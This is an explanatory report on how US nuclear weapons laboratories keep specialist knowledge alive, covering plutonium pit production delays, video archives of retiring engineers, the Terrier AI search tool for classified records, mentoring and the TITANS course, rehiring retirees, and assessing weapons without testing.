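Los Alamos took 18 years to produce replacement plutonium pits for the stockpile. According to Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, the laboratory made 31 pits for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011, about six a year. It made no more for the stockpile until 2024.

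Safety problems account for part of that gap. In 2013 Los Alamos suspended much of the work in its plutonium facility over criticality safety (the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions), and skilled workers whose work was suspended could not stay in practice there. The Los Alamos Study Group, a local organisation critical of pit production, has collected reports of safety problems at the laboratory that continue well into 2019. These reports cannot show how many pits the laboratory would otherwise have made, particularly if nobody had ordered any.

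Under a plan adopted in 2018, Los Alamos is to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River another 50. The first pit, for a new warhead called the W87-1, was late. According to the Department of Energy (2023), the laboratories and the Kansas City plant agreed in autumn 2022, after some practice builds, to change the design to make the pit easier to manufacture. Kansas City then needed time to produce certified versions of the redesigned components. The delay had little to do with forgotten skills. The explanation is the department's own, but it suggests that the practice builds exposed a problem before production began, as the Fogbank pilot plant should have done.

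Los Alamos built the first pit in the summer of 2024, and NNSA accepted it for the stockpile that October. The laboratory said the country had not done this since the 1980s. It presumably meant making the first pit for a new type of warhead, since it had made W88 pits much more recently. The laboratory had also kept some experience through the gap. It says that John Benner, the engineer who has overseen pit manufacture since 2022, has worked there for more than 30 years.

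A factory that can make one acceptable pit may not be able to make 30 a year. The laboratory's targets have changed repeatedly.

| Source of the target | Target for Los Alamos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA, March 2022 | First accepted pit in 2023 | October 2024 |
| Federal law | At least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026 | First target missed; later output classified |
| NNSA, March 2023 | An even chance of making at least 30 a year, by late 2030 | Not yet due |
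| NNSA, February 2026 | 60 a year by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |

The March 2022 and March 2023 targets come from the Los Alamos Study Group's *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported the legal targets and that NNSA refused to say whether it had met them. NNSA cannot have met the first legal target, for fiscal 2024, because that year ended on 30 September and NNSA did not accept its first pit until October.

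Officials have since sounded more confident, but they have not given production figures. In early 2026 the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said it had met or exceeded all its production objectives, and his deputy for weapons said it was ahead of schedule to reach 30 pits a year by 2028 (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 4*). That April the energy secretary told Congress that pit production had "just begun" (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). Mason and the secretary could both be right if the objectives were small.

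### Why pits are taking so long

Much of the delay comes from buildings and equipment. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, reports GAO's finding that Los Alamos had fallen behind in installing the equipment needed to make 30 pits a year. One reason was trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Another was that the laboratory had put its resources into finishing the first W87-1 pit, which showed that its staff could make a pit but slowed its preparations for making them regularly.

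The Savannah River plant should be complete by September 2035 and will cost more than $22 billion, over 300 times the Fogbank overrun. The two figures aren't comparable as measures of lost expertise, because the country would have to pay for most of the plant even if every machinist from Rocky Flats were still available to work. The $22 billion also excludes Los Alamos, so it understates the full cost of restoring pit production. At the April hearing, Representative Marcy Kaptur was still asking when Congress would get a complete estimate.

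A judge ruled in September 2024 that NNSA had not properly studied the environmental effects of using two sites for pit production, and ordered a new study and hearings, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*. The need for so many pits is also disputed. A study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that existing pits were ageing slowly, according to a summary NNSA released in August 2026. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to solve a problem that scientists say does not exist. If existing pits will last, the country has more time to train people to make new ones.

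None of this proves that the old skill has survived intact. Classification would hide many failed batches, and officials have an obvious reason to blame delays on late delivery of gloveboxes rather than on inexperienced workers. But no public evidence points to an unexplained production failure like Fogbank's.

Savannah River has to train a whole workforce before it makes its first pit. It is building a centre where recruits can practise without nuclear material, and the centre's first operations equipment had arrived by September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility*. Someone who was 25 when Rocky Flats stopped production will be 71 when the new plant is due to be finished, so the recruits will presumably have to learn mainly from Los Alamos staff. But Los Alamos will need the people best able to teach them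 if it is to reach 60 pits a year.

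## Archives, recorded interviews and searchable records

An experienced pit maker can train only a few recruits at a time and loses production time doing so, whereas a recording or report can reach any number of people, even after its author has died. The weapons laboratories have therefore spent more than thirty years interviewing retiring staff and organising old papers, and they now use AI to search some of this material. They have been much better at collecting it than at getting people to use it.

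### Recording Sandia's engineers

In the early 1990s Sandia had no new warheads to design, and many of the engineers who had worked on the existing ones were retiring. It had kept their drawings, reports and manuals, but not the explanations they had given one another in conversation. At Livermore, Art Hudgins had tried to put this kind of knowledge into a textbook and given up. Two Sandia engineers, Keith Johnstone and John Taylor, tried video instead, and started the Knowledge Preservation Project in about 1994. Sandia National Laboratories' press release *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* describes the project's methods. Beardsworth's *TECH NUGGET–Knowledge Preservation* (1996) reprinted Sandia's summary of them for utility companies that were also losing experienced staff.

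The project first had to decide whom to record. When it had interviewed about 50 people, it had another 150 on its list. The Kansas City plant, which ran a similar programme, chose processes as well as people. According to Route Fifty's *Kansas City nuclear facility captures expert know-how* (2004), staff there recorded a process if its expert was about to retire, if the plant seldom used it, or if two or three experts shared it and were not sure what the others did. A retirement list would miss this last problem, which can cause trouble even if nobody leaves.

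Each Sandia interviewee chose two colleagues to join the two-hour studio sessions. The colleagues jogged the interviewee's memory and could correct mistakes. Interviewers asked what technology had been available at the time, which solutions the engineers had considered, and why they had picked one over the others. They also asked for the best ideas that nobody would listen to. Drawings of a finished weapon don't show these ideas, and Johnstone thought some might become practical as technology improved.

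The project also filmed panels of up to eight people discussing a weapon or technology for about six hours before an audience that could ask questions. By August 1996 it had recorded nearly 400 hours of video, almost all of it classified, from about 60 interviews and 11 panels. Individual interviews would have averaged five or six hours, which is short for an account of a whole career, although some lasted 18 hours.

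### What an interview leaves out

Experts can't list everything they know, because they no longer notice much of it. They need someone to ask the right questions, and that person usually has to be an expert too. Sandia found this during the decade it spent making a documentary about its nuclear test crews. Al Chabai, who had worked on tests for decades, conducted most of the interviews. The producer, Myra Buteau, did some herself but told Sandia Lab News (2016) that she didn't know enough to ask what he asked. A laboratory that waits too long will run out of good interviewers as well as people to interview.

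Sandia's training videos used a more controlled method. *Video Streaming and Archiving Tools for use in Knowledge Preservation* (Davis-Sneddon, 2010) advised interviewers to script both the questions and possible answers, and to coach the expert to be brief. This probably makes a better training video, but an expert who follows the script is less likely to mention something the interviewer had not thought of.

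Even a skilled interviewer can record only what an expert is able to say or show. In *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023), Trinity Overmyer, who records weapons staff at Los Alamos, gives the example of a machinist who has learned over forty years how a part smells when it is right and how the sparks should look. A camera can film the sparks, but a trainee would still need practice to tell whether their own sparks looked the same. Overmyer says people learn this through hands-on work. Her videos can help them learn, but can't replace that work. They also can't preserve a fact that nobody knew, such as the role of the impurity in Fogbank.

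Old weapon parts can fill some of the gaps. Sandia National Laboratories has a collection of them. John Whitley, a manager in its training programme, says in Sandia's *Hardware from old nuclear weapons systems becomes valuable teaching resource* that engineers often learn more by handling the parts than by studying drawings and reports alone.

People watching a recording also can't ask new questions. Sandia National Laboratories held a three-day workshop to pass on its knowledge of civil nuclear waste. According to Sandia's *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management*, the organiser, Janette Meacham, thought the most valuable part was the experts' answers to questions from the audience. Sandia recorded the workshop, but later viewers will benefit from those answers only if they have the same questions.

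### Ten years on a server

Video is hard to search, so Sandia had somebody type out every interview. Its software linked the transcript to the recording in two-minute blocks. An engineer could type in "capacitor", choose a recording from the results and hear the word within two minutes. Typing was slow, but speech recognition was not yet a realistic alternative. Lisagor's *Application makes video library manageable with keywords* (2000) reported that it normally recognised only 15 to 18 percent of the speech.

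Sandia spent several hundred thousand dollars trying to build its own video management system before buying a commercial one for about $125,000, according to Datamation's *Case Study*. The project's leader, John Tissler, said the replacement did about 90 percent of what Sandia had wanted from its own system. Dozens of employees were using it by about 2001.

The collection eventually grew to more than 1,500 hours. McMahon (2019), in *Knowledge Management and Preservation in Selected Long-Term Activities*, says that it then sat on Sandia's classified network for over a decade, "available but unused". McMahon gives no viewing figures, and "unused" is hard to reconcile with the dozens of users in 2001. They may have stopped using the system or mostly watched the training exercises it also contained. But as a Sandia manager, McMahon had little reason to exaggerate the project's failure.

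The length of the recordings was probably part of the problem. Watching all 1,500 hours would take about nine months of full-time work. A keyword search is much quicker, but it only helps people who know what to look for. Suppose a new engineer is redesigning a switch that once failed in cold weather. If she has never heard of the failure, she won't search for it. A colleague who remembers it might warn her without being asked.

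In 2012 Sandia asked retirees to go through the tapes and pick out clips of five to ten minutes. It put these on the Sandia Weapons Channel, an internal website modelled on YouTube, where viewers could search for clips and rate them. Sandia therefore needed its experts both to make the recordings and to find the parts worth watching, and fewer of them would have been able to help with the second task a decade later.

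Someone also has to keep the recordings playable. Between 2002 and 2006, Sandia's general video service tried one streaming system, replaced it with another, returned to the first because of constant compatibility problems, and then adopted a third. Each change creates work for an archive, and little-used collections can easily be left on the old system.

There is very little evidence of how much these archives and interviews have helped. In 2010 more than 10,000 people watched over 25,000 hours of video on Sandia's general service, but that included live events and doesn't measure interest in the weapons interviews. The best figure comes from Sandia's civil nuclear waste programme, whose knowledge site received about 2,000 visits a month from 180 employees, according to Sandia Lab News. That is about eleven monthly visits each, which suggests that staff will use an archive if it is close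 to their daily work, though it doesn't show whether they found what they needed.

In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, Buffett (2013) concluded that neither Livermore's working environment nor its data system encouraged staff to capture or pass on tacit knowledge. Buffett, an Air Force nurse, wrote the paper as a student at the Air War College. She also claimed that the Energy Department had not recognised the possible loss of this knowledge. That claim overlooks nearly twenty years of work at Sandia, so her conclusion about Livermore needs support from other sources.

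No laboratory appears to have published a test of whether its archive improves anyone's work. A laboratory could run a fairly simple test by asking two groups of new engineers to diagnose an old fault whose cause is known, letting only one group use the archive, and comparing their answers.

### The library at Los Alamos

Sandia's project created new records, while Los Alamos has concentrated on those it already had. Its classified library, the National Security Research Center, grew out of one that Robert Oppenheimer set up during the war. The laboratory began work on the centre in 2018 and opened it in June 2019, and more than 40 people worked on it during the first two years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Archives for the future* (Snead, 2026) reports that the collection now contains tens of millions of items.

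Staff first added a reading room to the vault and a search tool on the classified network, which helped researchers find and request paper documents. Digitising the papers is a much larger job. In a recent pilot, a faster scanner saved 36 hours of work on six boxes, and the centre expects it eventually to do the work of eight to ten ordinary scanners.

Unlike interviews with retirees, old documents were written at the time and do not depend on memories from decades earlier. But they were written for colleagues who knew the background. A 1974 memo to a designer might include the instruction to apply "the usual correction", and someone with the complete memo fifty years later could have no idea what the correction was. To supply this context, the centre has to do more than copy pages, and it employs historians and librarians as well as people to run the scanners.

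In 2021 and 2022, 646 of the laboratory's employees retired and 3,353 joined, or about five newcomers for every retiree. The retirees could not have taught that many people individually, so the centre's staff also record experts on video for new employees.

Secrecy limits what a library like this can do. A reader needs a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning a work-related reason to see particular information. These rules reduce the damage one spy can do, but they make research harder. An engineer may have to read a report on a different warhead to find out that it is relevant, but she may struggle to show that she needs it before she has read it.

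### New results from old films

A successful project at Livermore shows that old records can still be useful. The United States conducted 210 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1962 and filmed them with multiple cameras at around 2,400 frames per second. *Weapon Physicist Declassifies Rescued Nuclear Test Films* reports that about 10,000 of the films were slowly decomposing in vaults around the country. Greg Spriggs, a weapon physicist, started a project in about 2012 to find, scan and reanalyse them. When his team opened the cans, some smelled of vinegar, a sign of decaying film.

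The Atomic Heritage Foundation reported that by March 2017 the team had found around 6,500 films and scanned 4,200, and that Spriggs expected the scanning to take at least two more years. The team had reanalysed only 400 to 500, about a tenth of those it had scanned. Livermore has put some of the declassified films on YouTube, including a second batch of 62 described in the laboratory's *LLNL releases newly declassified test videos*.

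Physicists can estimate an explosion's yield from the growth of its fireball. The scans showed the fireball's edge more clearly than the original analysts could see it. Spriggs said some of the earlier answers were "off by 20, maybe 30, percent", according to the public radio station NHPR. His team also found patterns that nobody had noticed, and specialists who identify the origin of nuclear explosions now use them.

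Errors of this size matter because physicists had checked their computer simulations against the old analyses, as Scientific American's *Blasts from the Past* explains. Suppose a bomb released 100 units of energy and the original analysts measured 80. A simulation that predicted 80 would have matched the measurement but been 20 percent too low. Nobody could have discovered the mistake if the films had not been kept.

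Today's warheads date from the years of underground testing, when there was no fireball to film and the laboratories measured yield by other methods. The finding therefore doesn't mean that their yield estimates are equally inaccurate. Spriggs was also talking about only some of the films.

The project worked because the films contained more information than anyone had extracted and physicists still understood how to interpret it. The relationship between a fireball and its yield is general physics, which someone born after the tests can learn. Other test data, such as the 1980s measurements that McNamara watched a retired employee annotate, may be harder to interpret. Scanning can preserve these measurements, but someone who remembers the instruments has to annotate them.

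### AI tools for classified records

Los Alamos had high hopes for AI before it had many results. In July 2021, the director of its research centre presented AI as the way to digitise, catalogue and search nearly eighty years of classified material (Ali, 2021, *The archives of the future*). That September, Ali promised weapons staff that they would soon have an automated research assistant comparable to Siri or Alexa (Ali, 2021, *Titan on the Red*).

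*Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot the laboratory recently launched for searching its weapons records. Terrier covers more than two million documents, including some from the closed Rocky Flats pit plant. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping how the main concepts in their field relate, so that the software could connect documents that used different terms. Older text-recognition software had often misread the scans, so documents were poorly indexed. The team has since rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to summarise them and extract keywords. Weapons experts can review these summaries and keywords.

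When someone asks a question, Terrier finds relevant documents and presents results from them, instead of composing a general answer as an ordinary chatbot might. Users can then ask follow-up questions. They can also check the source, which should make errors easier to catch, and searching by question may help people who don't know the right keyword. It cannot supply information missing from the documents. Los Alamos has not published figures on how often Terrier misses an important document or how many people use it.

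The case for automation is still strong. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, says one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's records. Even forty people would need fifty years, by which time few readers would have known any of the authors. But AI has not finished the job, and in December 2025 the division that runs the research centre still described its priority as preparing classified weapons data for AI (Schaeffer, 2025, *WRS Capabilities Booklet*).

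NNSA wants to make such tools available across the weapons complex. In June 2026 it announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, for secret data about nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) called it the first cloud environment with agency-wide authorisation for this type of data. The agency said the system already supported engineering, simulation and data analysis, and was giving design and production sites access to shared tools. It said the system would later connect the sites for real-time collaboration and run AI for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to science.

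FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported that NNSA had separately awarded Amazon $10 million to test "core AI concepts" in a classified cloud. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said that AI was changing too fast for the government's usual purchasing cycle of five to seven years, and he favoured using commercial cloud services to keep up. Sandia had learned a similar lesson about video software 25 years earlier.

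| System | Reported in use by mid-2026 | Planned or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Terrier, Los Alamos | Searches more than two million classified documents | Additional collections |
| NNSA's classified cloud | Shared engineering, simulation and data tools | AI for the Genesis Mission; real-time collaboration between sites |
| Amazon pilot | Contract awarded | Tests of AI in a classified cloud |
| AI in NNSA's own operations | Data matching and analysis; some emergency operations work | Fewer support staff |

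The plan for fewer staff comes from remarks in March 2026 by James Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer. He said cuts would "likely" be possible and that he would "absolutely" make them, even though nobody wanted to hear it. FedScoop's headline was firmer, predicting that AI gains "will lead to workforce cuts". The Energy Department also says one AI tool for emergency operations does work that would otherwise have required a large team of programmers.

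Wolff did not say which jobs would go. If he meant federal staff, the cuts would not directly affect the contractor's designers and archivists at Los Alamos. Judging whether a flaw in a warhead matters is also very different from programming, and no public evidence suggests that NNSA has used AI to replace the people who do it. But cuts could make the AI tools less useful. GAO found that staff reductions at the Internal Revenue Service threatened its ability to benefit from AI. For weapons records, people still have to prepare the files, decide who may see them and check the summaries. Jennifer Roos, Terrier's technical lead, says that most of the people who created the records have already left, so few people could spot a plausible mistake from memory.

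## Mentoring, training courses and bringing back retirees

A new engineer who can't follow an old memo can ask a colleague to explain it, as long as someone who understands it still works there. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise, or Chiles Commission, reported in 1999 that the laboratories and plants had trained people for half a century mainly through mentoring and on-the-job training. It thought they should continue to do so, but doubted that they had enough experienced staff with enough spare time to teach all the recruits they would soon need.

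The commission noticed that people in different jobs had lost different kinds of practice. Designers no longer had nuclear tests. Engineers could still check their work without tests, but they had no new weapons to assemble. Technicians would rarely use some of the techniques they needed, because some warhead parts last much longer than others.

By the time GAO reviewed the eight sites for its 2005 report, all of them had programmes for passing on knowledge. Most had formal mentoring, Los Alamos and Sandia ran long courses, and Livermore and some others used retirees as teachers.

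### Working beside a successor

The most direct method is to hire the successor before the expert leaves and have them do the job together. A retiring inspector's successor, for example, first watches, then inspects parts while the inspector watches, and finally works alone, asking for help only with doubtful parts. As they work, they come across questions that neither would have thought of in an interview. Pantex trains its technicians in roughly this way. Experienced employees teach newcomers until they qualify, and the newcomers then work under other experienced people.

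Managers told GAO that it helped to hire successors two to three years before an expected retirement, but the wait for a security clearance took up one to two of those years. A successor hired three years early might therefore work beside the expert for only one year, and one hired two years early might never work with the expert.

The site pays two people to do one job while an expert and a successor overlap. The critically skilled workforce of 2003 was losing perhaps 380 people a year to retirement, so a two-year overlap for each of them would have required about 760 extra posts, an increase of roughly 7 percent. That is not a large increase for a programme that depends on these people, but a manager whose budget covers one person per post can't hire the successor until the expert has gone. GAO recognised the problem, and two of the 20 managers it interviewed gave budgets as a reason for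 expecting a shortage of skilled staff within ten years.

Some sites did find the money to hire more critically skilled people than they lost. Between 2000 and 2003 the Nevada Test Site hired 2.71 for each one who left, partly to prepare for retirements. Kansas City hired 1.78 for each one who left, because its contractor thought it had about five years to pass on essential knowledge.

Even a long overlap between an expert and a successor can miss something important, because a mentor mostly teaches whatever comes up. If a plant uses a technique once every eight years, a two-year overlap will miss it three times out of four. The Chiles Commission suggested training technicians in several jobs, so that at least more than one person would know each rare technique. A plant can also stage a practice run before the expert leaves, but somebody has to remember that the technique exists and pay for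 a run that makes no product.

Livermore trained newer designers by having them reanalyse past nuclear tests with experienced staff, including retirees. According to the laboratory's managers, this sometimes produced new insights as well as training. It also has an advantage over ordinary work because the mentor already knows the result. If the newcomer predicts the result before seeing it, both can learn how good the newcomer's judgement is.

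Formal mentoring schemes vary in what they require. In 2005, Y-12 paired recruits with senior workers for six months while the recruits rotated through several jobs. A recruit could learn how the parts of the plant worked together, but probably not a difficult process, since the rotation left only a few weeks for each job. At Savannah River, scientists and engineers who had reached a certain level of management had to mentor newer staff to be considered for further promotion. This requirement gives busy senior staff a reason to take teaching seriously at little expense, though some will do only the minimum needed for promotion.

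Mentoring takes time from the people a laboratory can least spare. If fifty experienced designers each spent a day a week teaching, their laboratories would lose the work of ten full-time designers. A manager with a warhead deadline will be tempted to postpone the teaching, and nobody will notice the effect for years.

### The TITANS course at Los Alamos

Los Alamos tried to use its senior designers' time more efficiently by teaching newcomers in groups. In 1996, four years after the last American test, it started the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS). *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) describes it as a three-year course for 10 to 15 people from the two divisions that design weapons and write the simulation codes. Students spend up to 20 hours a week on it.

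That is about half a normal working week, so each student may give up a year and a half of other work. A class of 10 to 15 could take up 15 to 22 years of staff time, not counting the teachers' time. The course is voluntary, but in 2005 managers strongly encouraged people to take it, and Los Alamos officials compared completing it to earning a doctorate.

In about 2000, the TITANS course admitted a dozen people every two years and required a security clearance and a doctorate in physics or another relevant science, according to Fialka's *Wall Street Journal* article, *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*. Students now include engineers, chemists and materials scientists as well as physicists. The first part of the course helps them find out what they don't know, because no university degree covers all the science involved.

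Much of the teaching is about the simulation codes. Joyce Guzik, one of the three physicists who run the course, wants students to be able to estimate the answer before they run a simulation, and to question the result. She says that people often run a simulation and assume it is right. Senior staff had seen colleagues come to trust their codes too much during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

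In the final year, each student chooses a problem that a weapon has or might develop and writes a thesis about it. A panel then questions the student and passes or fails them. The thesis lets newcomers prove themselves to senior colleagues, as designers once did through nuclear tests. But the panel can judge only how well a student has argued, since the examiners may not know the right answer to a problem that nobody has solved.

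The early classes could learn from very experienced people. John Richter had designed 42 of the nuclear devices the United States tested, almost as many as China had ever tested. After he retired from Los Alamos in the late 1990s, the laboratory brought him back to lecture and to write one of the basic textbooks. Art Hudgins had abandoned a similar book at Livermore before testing ended.

Richter had been the laboratory's repairman in the 1960s. Colleagues gave him designs that might not work, and he changed something, tested the device, and changed something else if it failed. TITANS students had to work out the science behind his changes and express it in equations. This was a good way to turn his tacit knowledge into something other people could use, and the students could ask him about it as they worked. Richter doubted how far it could go, and told Fialka that it was "bull" to think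 a code could ever contain every secret.

Richter's lectures also show how a retired expert can be out of date and still worth listening to. His method depended on testing again after a failure, which his students could not do. If they copied it using a simulation, they would see only the kinds of failure that the code's equations allowed for. But he could tell them about real devices that had surprised everyone, including a design that worked twice and then failed twice because of hidden errors. That story gives students a good reason not to rely too much on two successes.

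Some TITANS graduates have done very well. One of the students Fialka met was Charles Nakhleh, then 33. In 2026 he became the deputy director in charge of all weapons work at Los Alamos, replacing Robert Webster, who retired after more than 40 years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Other News* (2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that another early graduate, Sandoval, has led its work on rebuilding the nuclear first stage of the W88 warhead for a refurbishment.

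These careers show that graduates stayed and that their employer trusted them, but not how much the course contributed. Los Alamos chose a few physicists with doctorates and gave them three years of contact with its most senior designers, so some of them would probably have reached the top even if the lectures had been poor. Sandoval had also learned a good deal from an earlier mentor.

A TITANS class of a dozen people every two years provides six recruits a year. On the simple model of a group of fifty designers whose training takes ten years, that would be more than enough if 5 percent of the group left each year, but less than half of what it needed if 10 percent left. The comparison is rough because the fifty worked at two laboratories and some TITANS students write codes instead of designing weapons. Even so, it suggests that keeping graduates matters at least as much as teaching them.

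### Has training become any faster?

Estimates of how long training takes have barely changed since the late 1980s, when designers spoke of five to ten years. In 2016, Los Alamos National Laboratory gave the same range for new weapons specialists and listed shortening their training among its aims. *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a Los Alamos physicist still gave that range for becoming "truly productive" in weapons design physics.

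The figures show no sign that three decades of courses have shortened training, but they are all impressions of experienced staff, and the 2016 figure was for weapons engineering. Newcomers have also had to learn without nuclear tests, so training that takes no longer than it used to could be an achievement. That depends on whether someone who counts as productive today can do what a productive designer could do in 1988, which nobody has measured.

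Los Alamos is trying to save time by putting more of its teaching online. John Scott, who leads the design division and teaches on TITANS, let students in one of his classes study more of the material on their own and submit classified homework electronically. The laboratory plans to do the same across TITANS. If students learn the explicit knowledge from recordings, they can spend their time with senior designers on questions that recordings can't cover. The danger is that a busy laboratory will rely on the recordings and cut the time with senior designers.

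Every new member of the team designing the W93 must work through online materials and take tests on them. Los Alamos estimates that this saves each person 55 hours of searching for information. That is useful, but it is only about a week and a half in training that takes years. The estimate is also the laboratory's own, and it doesn't measure how well people understand the information they find.

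Other courses are broader and shallower. Since 2019, about 4,000 Los Alamos employees have taken an introduction to nuclear weapons that consists of two online sessions and three half-days in a classified setting. A machinist or accountant might learn enough from it to recognise when something is important.

Sandia's Weapon Intern Program is somewhere between the two. It began in October 1998 as a two-year course for twelve people and was later shortened to one year. Sandia Lab News reported that the 30th class, with 23 graduates, finished in August 2025 after a year of coursework, team projects and visits to other sites. Despite its name, the programme also takes people who already have jobs elsewhere. According to Sandia Lab News, the 2024 class included staff from the Air Force, NNSA, Los Alamos and four production sites, who returned to their jobs afterwards.

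This mixture of people from different sites may be the most valuable part, because they get to know one another well enough to ask for help later. The Chiles Commission had recommended more exchanges between laboratories and factories for similar reasons. By 2005, Los Alamos and Savannah River were also lending each other staff who understood tritium.

### Bringing people back

A laboratory short of mentors can pay retirees to teach. They have the experience, and hiring them doesn't take anyone off a current project. The Chiles Commission recommended pairing recent retirees with new employees, and thought the retirees could also help with urgent work and with organising old records. Former engineers could explain why their colleagues had chosen a particular material, which a new team needs to know if nobody makes that material any more.

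Current employees had already told the commission that some retirees wanted to do the work themselves and leave everyone else out. An expert can often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it, and a manager with a deadline may be happy to let them. But the successor then learns very little and has to call the retiree again next time. A retiree who takes back a senior post can also delay the promotion of their intended successor. A laboratory can avoid some of this by hiring retirees to teach or review work while a current employee stays in charge.

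The commission wanted retired designers to sit on review panels, where their test experience would be most valuable. It said that laboratory employees on these panels should not be directly involved in the work under review. The same caution makes sense for retirees when a panel discusses a warhead they designed, since their reputations may depend on its findings. The commission also proposed keeping retired designers informed of new research, and limited the most important reviews to those who were "still competent".

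The commission's most ambitious idea was a Nuclear Weapons Workers Reserve, modelled on military reserves. Members would be people with rare skills who had left weapons work for other jobs. They would keep their security clearances, be paid to stay available, and return for a week or two each year to do real work beside current staff. The commission did not want reservists for jobs that a recruit could learn in a few months.

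A reserve would have clearances and contracts already in place in an emergency. It could also take little working time, since twenty-five reservists serving two weeks a year would together work about as many days as one full-time employee. But two weeks a year might not be enough to keep a designer's judgement sharp, particularly if nothing difficult came up. Reservists would also age. Richter would now be in his nineties, and even the youngest designers with test experience could have retired by the early 2040s.

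Six years later, GAO found that retired workers at Livermore were passing on knowledge to newer staff and recording it in documents and on video. This was closer to the commission's plan for retirees to teach than to its reserve. At the Nevada Test Site, engineers who had designed instruments for underground tests were to teach classes for junior staff.

Several sites also had a kind of reserve within their own workforce. In 1999 the commission found no plans for recalling skilled people who had moved to other work at the same site. By 2003 Los Alamos was filling 550 of 631 critical posts with internal candidates, and Livermore counted on people with the right skills who were temporarily doing other work. These staff often had clearances, but the arrangement works only at a site with enough other interesting work to keep them.

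Pit production has relied on workers from a closed plant. As Rocky Flats shut down, other sites hired some of its staff, who brought their skills and clearances. *Knowledge transfer* (Bartman, 2021) reports that in 2021, 32 years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits, Los Alamos was still using the experience of former Rocky Flats employees to prepare for its own pit production. Hiring these people moved their knowledge to a new site but did not yet pass it on to younger staff.

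Legal rules complicate retirees' return to work. American tax law generally prevents a company's pension plan from paying people younger than 59½ who still work for the company, so a 57-year-old designer may have to leave the company entirely to draw a pension. A retired federal employee who takes another federal job usually has the new salary reduced by the amount of the pension unless the agency obtains a waiver. Former officials who join a contractor may not represent it before the government on contracts or disputes they handled themselves.

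These rules still allow a good deal of advising and teaching. For example, Wendy Baca retired from the federal side of the weapons programme in 2012 and became an adviser at Los Alamos. She later managed a plutonium office there, worked at Sandia, and joined a private company's programme to preserve weapons knowledge, according to the podcast notes for *Wendy Baca*.

### Retiring gradually

It would often be simpler if experts reduced their hours before leaving. They could keep their clearances and stay up to date while handing over a little more of the job each month. The successor would also work alone on some days and could save questions for the days the expert was in.

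Congress authorised phased retirement for federal employees in 2012. Someone who already qualifies for a pension works half time, receives half pay and about half the pension, and normally has to spend at least a fifth of their working hours mentoring (four hours in a 20-hour week). The agency has to agree to each case, and few people across the government have taken part. The scheme covers only federal staff, such as NNSA's overseers, and not the designers and technicians who work for contractors.

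NNSA did nearly the opposite in 2025. Its deferred resignation offer paid departing employees, most of them retiring, to stay at home until they left. Counting only salaries, the same money would have kept them all working half time for twice as long. That would not have cut staff as quickly as the government wanted, but their successors could have asked them questions during that time.

The contractors had an informal version twenty years earlier. NNSA managers told GAO that some staff had stayed past retirement age partly to train newer workers in critical skills. This probably worked well while they stayed, but the managers expected them to start leaving in 2006.

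### What the sites measure

The Chiles Commission wanted the weapons sites to find out whether their training worked. In 1999 neither TITANS nor Sandia's course had an agreed measure of success, and the commission said they needed one before anyone could decide how much formal teaching to add to on-the-job training. It also recommended regular checks on whether the country still had the skills to carry out a nuclear test, including rarely practised ones such as lowering instruments into a deep shaft.

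The measures GAO found in 2005 were mostly about staffing. Sites reported how many job offers people accepted, how many critical posts were vacant, the average age of staff and how many had left. NNSA officials considered average age and vacancies especially good signs of whether contractors were recruiting, developing and keeping skilled people.

But average age can fall while a site loses experience. The managers who expected the older trainers to start leaving in 2006 also expected those departures to start lowering the average age that year, so the sites would appear to improve on NNSA's measure while losing their trainers.

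A low vacancy rate can also hide a shortage of expertise. Only 2 percent of critical posts were vacant at any point in 2003, but a site still has a shortage if a 35-year-old fills a post and has to telephone a retired predecessor with every hard question. The site will discover the shortage when the predecessor is no longer available. Managers could detect it earlier by recording how often new staff need such help and what they ask about. If the calls become rarer and the questions harder, the successor is probably learning.

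Sandia says that graduates of its programme often move into leadership, as Nakhleh did after TITANS at Los Alamos. A fairer test of the courses would compare graduates with similar colleagues who did not take them. Los Alamos could do this fairly easily because TITANS is voluntary, although people who choose to spend three years on it are probably more committed to weapons work from the start.

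## Judging weapons without testing them

A laboratory can train its newcomers carefully and still not know how good their judgement is. Until 1992 it could find out by exploding a device in Nevada. Martz (2014), a Los Alamos account of the change, describes testing as the most important tool weapons designers had used for fifty years. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a nuclear test as, in some sense, the ultimate "peer review" of a design. Without tests, the laboratories have had to rely much more on experts checking one another's work, even though experts can agree and still be wrong.

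### The annual assessment

When President Clinton announced his support for a complete test ban in August 1995, he also ordered a yearly assessment of whether the weapons in the stockpile were safe and reliable, and whether any problem required a nuclear test. Officials at first called the assessment "annual certification".

Congress later asked five outside experts to judge whether the process was good enough. They became known as the Foster Panel, after their chairman, John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and they included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. The first of their four reports, *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999), explained how the process worked.

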